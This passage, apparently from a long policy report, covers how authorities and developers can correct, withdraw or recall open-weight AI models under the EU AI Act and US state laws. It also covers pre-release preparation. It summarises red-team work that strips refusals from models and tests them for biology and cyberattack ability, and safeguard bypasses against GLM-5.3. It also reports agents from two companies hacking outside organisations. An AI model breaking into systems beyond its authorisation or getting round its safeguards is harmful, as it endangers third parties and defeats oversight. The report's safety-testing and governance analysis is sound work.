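When 70% of use is hosted, persuading the last few providers helps about as much as getting a quarter of local users to update. The last row is more typical of a small model that runs on a laptop, where inference providers matter less and the volunteers who compress models matter more. These percentages are invented, and a real developer would have to estimate them from incomplete data.

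Corrections are also less likely to reach harmful use than other use, because people who want to misuse a model have reasons to run it themselves. They avoid a provider's monitoring, they can use a derivative without safeguards, and no one can make them install an update. If 90% of harmful requests run on local copies and the developer corrects 90% of the remaining 10%, only 9% of harmful use stops, even though the developer has corrected 63% of use overall. Some people whom a provider blocks will then download a copy, which reduces the benefit further.

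Some evidence suggests that harmful uses are common among people who choose altered models. 10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub built to work with models stripped of their safeguards, and classified 25% of them as explicitly malicious. The rest could have served either legitimate or harmful purposes. The 25% is a share of applications, not of people or requests, and it does not describe local users in general, most of whom run unaltered models for ordinary reasons.

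Corrective measures by hosting providers may work better against misuse of the largest models, because few criminals can run those models themselves. A provider that filters requests may stop many people who have no practical alternative. The benefit shrinks as volunteers publish smaller versions of the models and hardware gets cheaper.

Accidental harm, such as wrong medical advice, follows the 37% figure more closely because users do not choose where to run a model in order to cause it. The remaining users may still be at higher than average risk. A small clinic with no technical staff, running a file that someone installed a year ago, is less likely than a large hospital to see an advisory or notice that the doses are wrong.

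## What authorities can order when copies cannot be recalled

If a developer does not take corrective measures voluntarily, the European Commission can order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing. But the order applies only to the developer, which cannot delete copies on other people's computers. California and New York can penalise a large developer for failing to report an incident, but neither state's law allows authorities to order a model withdrawn.

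The Commission alone enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, while national authorities enforce most of the rules for AI systems (European Parliament Members' Research Service, 2026). If a national authority traces a fault in a hospital's software to the underlying model, it can use Article 88 of the AI Act to ask the Commission to act.

### Requests for information

The Commission's mildest power is to request information. According to *Article 91*, a page in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the Commission may request the documents that a provider has to keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue", a formal discussion with the provider.

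After an incident involving a downloaded copy, a developer can give the Commission its safety tests, search records and letters to hosting platforms. It should also explain why it has no prompts from that copy, because the Commission can fine it for an incomplete answer. Article 91 covers only providers of general-purpose models, so the Commission cannot use it to get the prompts from the clinic or inference provider that holds them.

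The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission also asked how developers monitor a model's use after release. A developer that only publishes weights would have to describe outside searches and reporting channels, because it has no usage logs. If a provider ignores a request, the Commission can send a second one and then impose a fine.

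### Evaluating a model that anyone can download

Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can test a model itself if the provider's answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do this and request access to the model. The scientific panel, an expert group that advises the AI Office, can prompt an investigation by issuing an alert.

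The office needs the company to give it access to a hosted model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) therefore lets it demand access to the weights, source code and servers, up to everything the provider's own employees can reach. The office can download an open-weight model and test it without telling the developer. It can do the same with public derivatives, even though most of their makers are not providers and have no duty to cooperate.

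Evaluation is the only step that publishing the weights makes easier. After the Belgian hospital attack in the earlier example, the office could compare the derivative with the original release and check the developer's account of what the model contributed. The office still needs the developer's help with anything unpublished, such as training code or a private version with fewer safeguards.

### Measures and binding commitments

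The European Commission's *Article 93* lists what the Commission may request from a provider "where necessary and appropriate":

- measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and EU representatives;
- measures to reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it;
- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

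The Commission can fine a provider that does not comply with these measures, even though the article calls them "requests". The first item omits Article 55, so the Commission cannot use that item to make a provider file a missing incident report, but it can fine the provider for breaking Article 55.

Only the second item requires an evaluation first, so the wording favours the Commission if it orders a recall without one. A developer could argue that a recall is more drastic than a safety improvement and needs at least as much evidence. The Commission would still have to show that the recall was necessary and appropriate, which would be difficult without an evaluation.

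For an open-weight model, measures to reduce risk are likely to achieve more than a recall. The Commission could require the developer to publish a corrected version, send the hashes of a dangerous derivative to hosting platforms, or warn the people at risk. It could also make the developer ask inference providers to stop serving the model, but the providers could refuse.

The AI Office may hold another structured dialogue before the Commission requests a measure. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. An open-weight developer should offer only what it can do itself. For example, it can promise to contact the ten largest inference providers by a certain date, but would be unwise to promise that all ten will drop the model.

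The Commission can reopen a closed fine case if the provider breaks its commitments or if the model's systemic risk changes significantly. The second ground matters for open-weight models because someone else could publish a much more dangerous derivative after the case closes.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens fine proceedings. It needs only an apparent breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The power is most useful before a developer uploads the weights, or in the first hours afterwards.

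A developer might challenge the Commission's power to order interim measures in court. The Commission created that power in its procedural rules, which it based on Articles 92 and 101 of the Act. Those articles authorise rules for evaluations and fine proceedings, but neither mentions interim measures.

### What withdrawal and recall mean for a file

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to prevent an AI system in the supply chain from being made available on the market. It defines recall as any measure that aims to get a system back from deployers, take it out of service or disable it. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 3* shows that the July 2026 amendments left both definitions unchanged.

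Both definitions are for AI systems, yet Article 93 speaks of withdrawing or recalling a model. The Act does not define either term for models. The natural solution is to apply the same definitions by analogy, with these results:

| Copy | Withdrawal | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's download page | The developer can delete the file | Nothing to recall, because nobody runs this copy |
| A volunteer's mirror | Arguably outside the definition | Nothing to recall, because nobody runs this copy |
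| An inference provider's servers | The inference provider would have to stop selling access | The inference provider would have to switch the model off |
| A hospital's own server | No effect | The hospital would have to stop using the model |
| A hobbyist's laptop | No effect | Outside the definition |

A volunteer who mirrors the weights may not be making the model available on the market, because the Act defines that as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, even if free of charge. The volunteer may have no commercial purpose, though the company hosting the file arguably does. A hobbyist's copy falls outside the definition of recall, which covers systems made available to deployers, because the Act does not count people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes as deployers.

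The developer cannot disable downloaded copies, so it can only recall a model by asking people to stop using it. Suppose a model is on 10,000 machines, of which 6,000 belong to hobbyists, 3,500 to organisations the developer has never heard of and 500 to companies it can identify. The definition covers at most the 4,000 machines that do not belong to hobbyists. If the developer writes to the companies it can identify and they all agree to stop, it has recalled 5% of the copies, though those copies may account for much more than 5% of the use.

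This does not necessarily put the developer in breach. Both definitions cover measures "aiming" at a result, so a serious attempt can meet them even if most copies survive. The Commission can fine a provider for failing to carry out a measure only if the failure was intentional or negligent. A developer would have a good defence if it did everything in its power, but not if it deleted its own page and contacted nobody.

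The Commission could avoid this argument by ordering specific steps with deadlines instead of a "recall". For example, it could order the developer to delete the official weights by Friday, notify the named inference providers by Monday and report their answers within two weeks. The developer can obey such an order, and the AI Office can check whether it did.

Signatories to the *Code of Practice* have made a similar promise. Under Measure 4.2, they proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable or likely to become so soon, signatories commit to restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, and to reduce the risks and reassess them, all without waiting for an order. The measure makes no exception for published weights, so a signatory that finds its open-weight model too dangerous must still do whatever remains possible.

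### Companies that can disable their own product

A company that sells a finished product often has more control than the developer of the model inside it. Under Article 20 of the Act, a provider that has reason to think its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and tell its distributors and, where applicable, its deployers. If the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, the provider must also investigate the cause and inform the national authority. The Omnibus has postponed Article 20 and the other duties in its part of the Act.

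Suppose a company sells hospitals a high-risk triage tool built on an open-weight model, and the tool starts sending urgent patients home. If the tool runs on the company's servers, the company can switch it off the same day. If it runs on the hospitals' computers, the company may be able to disable it through an update or a licence check. If neither works, the company still has a list of customers to call, which the model's developer does not have. The company can later replace the model and switch the tool back on.

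An order to the company would work much better for those patients than an order to the developer. But the model would remain available to everyone else, including other companies whose products may share the fault.

### Orders to platforms and inference providers

The Commission's powers under Articles 91 to 93, and its power to order interim measures, apply only to providers of general-purpose models. A platform does not become a provider by hosting someone else's model, and a company that runs an unmodified copy for inference generally does not either. Either can become one by taking on the provider's role itself, for example by retraining the model beyond the one-third threshold.

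National authorities can act against more companies, but mainly under the rules for AI systems. Under Article 79, they can require an operator to correct, withdraw or recall a system that presents a risk and breaks the Act. "Operator" includes distributors and deployers as well as providers. An inference provider that offers a finished chatbot supplies an AI system, so an authority could use this power against it. But the Act sets few requirements for ordinary chatbots, so the authority might find no breach. An inference provider that sells only raw access to a model is harder to classify, because a model normally needs other components, such as a user interface, to become a system.

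Another EU law, Regulation 2019/1020 on market surveillance, lets national authorities require the removal of online content about a dangerous product when nothing else would eliminate a serious risk. The AI Act extends that regulation to AI systems, but not expressly to models. An authority could therefore use it more easily against a page offering a dangerous hiring tool than against one offering only a model's weights.

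Authorities may be able to reach hosting platforms through the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. A platform can lose its protection from liability if it knows a file is illegal and leaves it up, and national courts and authorities can send it orders about specific illegal content. But an order must be based on another law that makes the content illegal.

If the Commission orders a developer to withdraw a model, the copies still on offer in the EU do not seem to become illegal content as a result. A lawyer could argue that they do, but a platform hosting a copy seems to have the stronger argument. It could reply that the order binds only the developer and that the volunteer who uploaded the copy had a valid licence. The exception is a file that is illegal in itself, as a model made to generate child sexual abuse images would be in a country that bans such models.

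Until lawmakers or a court settle these questions, the AI Office would probably have to rely on platforms and inference providers to cooperate voluntarily.

### What California and New York can enforce

Neither state's law lets an official order a developer to correct, withdraw or recall a model. But large developers must publish and follow safety frameworks that describe how they respond to critical safety incidents, and these could still lead to some correction. For example, a large developer might write that it will remove the official weights and notify inference providers within 48 hours. If it then did nothing, the state's attorney general could seek a penalty. A developer that promised only to "take appropriate action" would be much harder to penalise, so cautious developers have a reason to keep their frameworks vague.

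New York comes closest to a ban with its disclosure requirement. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement listing its owners, addresses and contacts. It must also pay a share of the office's costs. The New York State Senate text sets a penalty of $1,000 for each day without the statement, or about $365,000 a year. The developer can end the breach by filing the statement, regardless of how dangerous its model is.

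### Fines and penalties

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the EU's maximum fine, which is far higher than the penalties in either state.

| Law | Maximum | Who can be penalised |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Any provider of a general-purpose model |
| California | $1 million per violation | Large frontier developers |
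| New York | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Large frontier developers |

The two EU limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million, while one with a turnover of €40 million could face up to €15 million, or 37.5% of its turnover. The Commission must keep the fine proportionate, and it considers any commitments the provider has made under Article 93 or the *Code of Practice*.

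The Commission can fine a provider for breaching the Act, mishandling an information request, refusing access for an evaluation or failing to carry out a measure. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The European Commission generally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct is continuing, the five years start when it ends. Failing to report an incident probably counts as continuing conduct until the developer reports it, so a developer could not count on avoiding a fine by staying silent for five years.

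The state penalties apply when a developer fails to report an incident, fails to publish or send required documents, makes prohibited false statements or violates its own framework. A large developer that failed to report three incidents could owe up to $3 million in California and $7 million in New York (one penalty of $1 million and two of $3 million). For a developer with just over $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million penalty is just under 0.2% of that revenue.

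Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but these penalties do not apply to them. If a start-up with $80 million in revenue trained a model above the 10^26 threshold, published the weights and then hid a reportable death, it would break both laws but owe no civil penalty under either. The revenue of affiliated companies counts, so a small laboratory owned by a very large company could still face these penalties. New York's act leaves duties under other laws in place, but it does not let private individuals sue for breaches of the act.

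The gap matters for open-weight models because a small company that publishes its weights can distribute a model as widely as a large company can. The small company needs enough money to train the model, but not the servers to run it for millions of people.

### Two hosted models withdrawn in June 2026

An order can work quickly when the developer controls access to the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a letter from the US government that arrived at 5:21 pm on 12 June. The directive, issued under export controls, barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the hosted models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To ensure compliance, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer.

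The government later let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5, according to the German broadcaster DW. It lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to security conditions. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's announcement that exporting the models no longer required a licence. Anthropic restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

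Whether the order was justified is a separate question. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that the demonstration it had seen revealed only minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could find without a bypass.

The government stopped all use of the models, readmitted a few users and reversed the order after 18 days, all by acting through a single company. If Anthropic had published the weights in May, the same letter could have stopped it from distributing more copies, but foreign users could have kept running the ones they had. The legal basis would also have been weaker, because US export rules generally exempt software and technology that are already public. The government would have had less to bargain with too, since Anthropic could not have offered to restore access that people still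 had.

### How the EU has used its powers so far

As of early December 2026, the AI Office has not publicly used its powers against a named open-weight developer, and the Commission has not announced an Article 93 measure against any model. Some open-weight developers may have received information requests in August, but the Commission did not name the recipients. Meta and Mistral, which both publish weights, did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the requests went mainly to companies not already in informal contact with the office, citing Agence Europe.

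The public cases all involve hosted models. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more detail, including how many incidents had occurred and what they had changed in response.

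On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", Cornelißen reports. He was answering a question about OpenAI's agents, which OpenAI could switch off.

In an open letter summarised by Uuk, several civil society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to move on from information requests to evaluations, removal from the market and fines. They also want the EU to be able to check providers' claims about training compute and test results. The AI Office can already repeat many of those tests on an open-weight model by downloading it, but training compute is much harder to check from the weights alone.

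## What has to be prepared before the weights are published

After an incident, a developer can use only what it set up before release. It cannot add a fingerprint to copies that people have already downloaded, or write to users whose addresses it never collected. Some preparations take a few days, but others, such as choosing the training data, have to happen months before release.

### Contacts, versions and fingerprints

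A developer needs an incident contact that someone answers at any hour, because the shortest reporting deadlines include nights and weekends. If a hospital emails a general address at 18:00 on Friday and nobody reads the message until 9:00 on Monday, other hospitals go 63 hours without a warning. If a court decided that the developer learned the facts when the email arrived, only nine hours of New York's 72-hour deadline would remain. Staffing a desk for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time employees, but a small developer can have staff take turns carrying an emergency phone. Whoever has the phone needs the authority to take down the official weights and start a report.

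Signatories to the *Code of Practice* must already publish contact details, but only so that the AI Office and companies building on the model can request documentation. Those companies may wait up to 14 days for an answer, which is far too slow for an incident. The *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* of Thinking Machines, an American company that publishes open-weight models, is closer to what incident reporting needs. It sets out how security researchers should report a flaw, what response they can expect and when the company will treat their work as authorised. An incident contact also has to work for people with no technical knowledge, such as a nurse or a fraud victim.

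Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that it keeps a 24-hour duty roster. The Hugging Face page for its latest large model, *GLM-5.3*, has detailed benchmark notes but no incident contact, so someone who downloads the model there would not learn how to reach the people on duty.

Each released file needs a version number and a published hash, so that investigators can tell a faulty release from a corrected one. The developer should publish the hashes on its own website as well as on the hosting platform, because an intruder who replaces the weights on the platform could replace the hash there too. Under the Code, signatories keep old versions of their model documentation until ten years after the model reaches the market, and it makes sense to keep the matching weights for as long.

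Investigators cannot check hashes when a suspect model runs on a server they cannot inspect. They can still identify the model's family with a fingerprint, the set of secret questions described earlier, if the developer planted and tested it before release.

The developer also needs an advisory channel, such as a mailing list, that users can join when they download the model. Otherwise it may have a correction ready but no way to tell a clinic that is using the model. The list should carry only safety notices, since people unsubscribe from marketing. A machine-readable version would let inference providers check automatically for warnings about the files they run.

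### Agreements and licence terms

The developer has the most influence over inference providers just before release. Providers want to offer a popular new model on its first day, so the developer can give them the files early in return for an agreement on incidents. After publication, they can download the files without agreeing to anything. A useful agreement would commit the provider to:

- name a contact and say which release it runs under which product name;
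- notify the developer of serious harm, without sharing customers' conversations;
- preserve relevant logs when the developer asks;
- answer a request to filter or withdraw the model within a fixed number of hours.

These terms save a developer from having to find the right person at ten companies while their logs expire. Hosting platforms and the groups that compress models need similar agreements about mirrors and dangerous derivatives. *GLM-5.3*, a review of that model's release by the Italian technology firm noze, reports that eight days after the model was published, the original had 94,403 downloads and compressed copies from a single group, Unsloth, had 74,544.

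A developer can also use the licence to ask people to report incidents, but under a permissive licence this is only a request. As the software company Lushbinary explains, the MIT licence requires people to include the copyright notice and licence text with copies, but not to report their use. Neither MIT nor Apache 2.0 requires anyone to report an incident, join the advisory list, preserve logs, leave a fingerprint intact or install a correction.

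Apache 2.0 requires people who redistribute a work to pass on the attribution notices in its NOTICE file, if it has one, so a developer could put its incident contact there, next to its name. A lawyer might argue that a contact address is not an attribution notice, and many people who upload derivatives leave out licence information anyway, but adding the address takes little effort.

Z.ai went further with GLM-5.3, whose licence follows the MIT text almost word for word but adds one condition. A company that sells access to models and has more than $10 billion in annual revenue, counting its affiliates, must pass a Z.ai security review before using the model commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers, so it could presumably ask for incident notices. The condition does not cover smaller inference providers or companies that only relay requests to a model hosted by someone else. According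 to noze, the condition also means that the licence does not meet the standard definition of open source.

That loss matters less for models with systemic risk, because the AI Act gives such models no open-source exemption. Some companies may still avoid a licence their lawyers have not seen before. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, under the plain MIT licence, had almost five times as many downloads as GLM-5.3, but it is also much easier to run, so the download figures are weak evidence of the licence's effect.

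### Testing the model an attacker could make

None of these arrangements changes what the weights can do, so a developer has to test the model on the assumption that someone will remove its safeguards. OpenAI accepted this in its model card for gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tested the model this way before publishing the weights.

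OpenAI imagined an attacker with skilled staff, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. The attacker could train gpt-oss-120b further but could not build an equivalent model from scratch. OpenAI then acted as this attacker, making private versions of the model that almost never refused a dangerous request and training them to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity.

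The researchers compared the results with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For biology, they also compared the results with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

The modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four internal biology tests and scored lower on the other three. It was much worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. In tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with web browsing. On most biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to release.

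The extra training achieved little in cybersecurity. The modified model scored below o3, and no model completed any of the five simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the modified model would need 367 attempts to reach a 75% success rate on professional-level hacking challenges. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but would risk detection on a live network. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that even the modified versions did not reach the High level, and the company released the original model.

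OpenAI was testing a product it wanted to release, so the details of the method matter. The researchers made the test stricter by not giving the rival open-weight models the same extra training, which probably overstated how far gpt-oss was ahead. But the test could also have missed some of the danger, because the training data was fairly small, the software tools were simple, and most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. A more inventive attacker might have got more out of the model.

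The researchers also warn against judging a release only by what it adds to existing models. Suppose eight releases in a row each score 3 points above the best open-weight model available at the time. Each developer can call its own contribution small, but the best score has risen by 24 points. A developer therefore also needs a limit that does not rise as other models improve.

Other developers have adopted the approach. Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in July 2026, describes tests of the company's Inkling models with their refusals removed, and tests by four outside organisations. The altered versions gave no help with weapons or cyberattacks beyond what existing open-weight models give, and the company published the weights.

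A developer should keep its worst-case versions of the model under strict security so that it can compare them with any derivative involved in an attack. If the derivative is much more capable, the original risk assessment was wrong and any Model Report based on it needs updating.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Testing can show that a model is too dangerous to publish, but it cannot make the model safe. Developers can filter the training data to try to keep the model from learning dangerous things. The amount of filtering matters. OpenAI cut several biology datasets for gpt-oss by about half, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's biological ability.

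In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the material much more thoroughly. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, and varied only the filtering. Their strong filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase. In a weaker version, a second program checked the flagged documents in the final phase and kept the harmless ones, which reduced the share removed in that phase to 4.96%. The second program used less than 1% as much computing as the training did.

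The researchers measured the effect with questions about facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. The filtered models did no better than chance on one version of the test, but they did as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, using up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens of relevant text. These models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models protected by the best earlier methods, which developers apply after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid one of those earlier protections but did not bring back the filtered knowledge.

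O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge several limits. An attacker who can manage a hundred training steps can probably manage thousands, so the greater obstacle may be finding good data. The research dataset they used had cost its makers over $200,000. A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool. No defence they tried withstood a combination of attacks. Their models were also small, and they tested them with multiple-choice questions, which are very different from laboratory work.

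Filtering also seems to work for specialised knowledge but not for behaviour such as producing toxic text. It would probably do little to stop a companion app from encouraging self-harm or a model from writing fraudulent emails, because neither depends on rare facts.

A follow-up, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), removes single tokens instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford train a classifier to mark the dangerous tokens, so that the model can still learn from the rest of the page. According to a review of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this removed the unwanted ability with less damage to useful ones, and it worked better as models grew. But Rathi and Radford tested no model above about 7 billion weights, less than a hundredth of GLM-5.3's 753 billion. They warn that a very capable model might learn a dangerous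 skill from the few examples that slip through, and that filtering should not be the only safeguard.

Filtering documents may also miss skills that a model learns by practice. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws by letting it attempt cyber tasks in controlled environments. Its score on a test of exploiting such flaws rose from 24.4% to 54.4%, and Z.ai wrote that the model's cyber ability had developed faster than expected. For skills like these, the developer's irreversible decision is which tasks to reward during training.

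### Opening access in stages

Measure 5.1 of the Code commits signatories to safety measures that are appropriate and sufficiently robust under attack, given how they release the model. One of its examples is staged access. A developer can hold back the weights at first, start with vetted users, and widen access as monitoring results come in. Signatories do not have to choose this method, but the usual alternative, filtering a model's inputs and outputs, stops working once people run their own copies.

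Staging gives the developer a period when it can still see and reverse incidents. Real complaints during this period will also show whether the incident contact works. The weights must not leak in the meantime. Signatories have to protect them until publication, unless the model is less capable than one that people can already download.

Z.ai began a staged release of GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, starting with security partners and hosted access. It said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards. It also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, and reported that its models had already found more than 2,400, over a thousand of them serious. The weights appeared on 25 August, three days early.

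Tests after publication suggest that the delay did little to make the weights themselves less dangerous. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but others also found the model unusually capable. The US government's AI testing centre called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 complex attack simulations at least once, the firm's best recorded result for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

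The eleven days gave defenders a head start, though many organisations need longer to install a patch. A harder problem is that Z.ai announced the length of the delay before its partners had finished testing. Z.ai says it finished the evaluations before publishing, but announcing a date in advance creates pressure to finish on time.

Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages, only when the evidence supports it, and accepts that a model may never reach the last stage. The company has not yet decided what evidence is enough. Before the first stage, a developer can at least write down which results would prevent the next one.

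The plan should cover smaller versions too. Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash while still holding back the main model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. If a smaller version has much of the same ability, holding back the larger one achieves less.

### Whether the burden is worth it

The main objection to this preparation is that it discourages open release. A small company cannot spend millions of dollars imitating an attacker, so it may keep its model on its own servers or never release it. Researchers then lose a model they could have examined, and large firms face one fewer competitor. Defenders also lose models they could have used. Axios reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform investigated with Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 because guardrails had kept leading American models from helping.

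The danger can also look greater than it is. In July 2026, American and British government institutes tested Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that involved attacking software. It never managed to run code of its choice, the most severe outcome, while the best hosted models did so on an average of 20 of the tasks with their safeguards off. But the results for GLM-5.3 came only weeks later, so this evidence quickly became dated.

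The usual reply is that precautions should grow with the risk a model adds. Tse and colleagues would reserve the most intensive testing and outside audits for releases that exceed the best hosted models. Releases that match those models would get standard tests, and those well behind would get lighter ones. Özcan and colleagues also favour tiers. *Can open weight models ever be safe*, from the European think tank CFG, suggests that only verified users might get the weights of some future models. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) adds that when two tests are equally effective, a regulator should accept the less burdensome one. Researchers would first have to measure how effective and how burdensome each test is, which few of them do.

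The reply is convincing for the expensive measures, but a developer has to test a model to learn how much risk it adds. Cheap public benchmarks can serve as a first check. A model that scores far below existing open-weight models on all of them probably does not need to be tested with a simulated attack costing millions.

Cost is a much weaker objection to hashes, a contact and an advisory list, which are inexpensive for developers of any size. Developers subject to the EU's incident duties have usually spent millions of dollars on training alone, so the cost of an emergency phone is not a serious reason for them to keep a model closed.

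### Readiness checklist

Before uploading the weights, a developer should be able to confirm each of these:

- Someone with authority to act answers a test call to the incident contact on a Sunday night.
- Every file has a version number and a hash, published in two places, and the developer has its own copy of the weights.
- The fingerprint survives compression and fine-tuning, and a timestamping service has a hash of the secret.
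- Subscribers to the advisory list have received a test message.
- The main hosting platforms, inference providers and compression groups have agreed in writing what they will report, preserve and take down.
- The model's page and licence explain how to report an incident.
- The developer has tested a version without refusals and with extra training, and has kept both the version and the results.
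- A written record explains what the developer left out of the training data and which skills it chose to reward.
- Staff know which test results would stop the release, and who can stop it.
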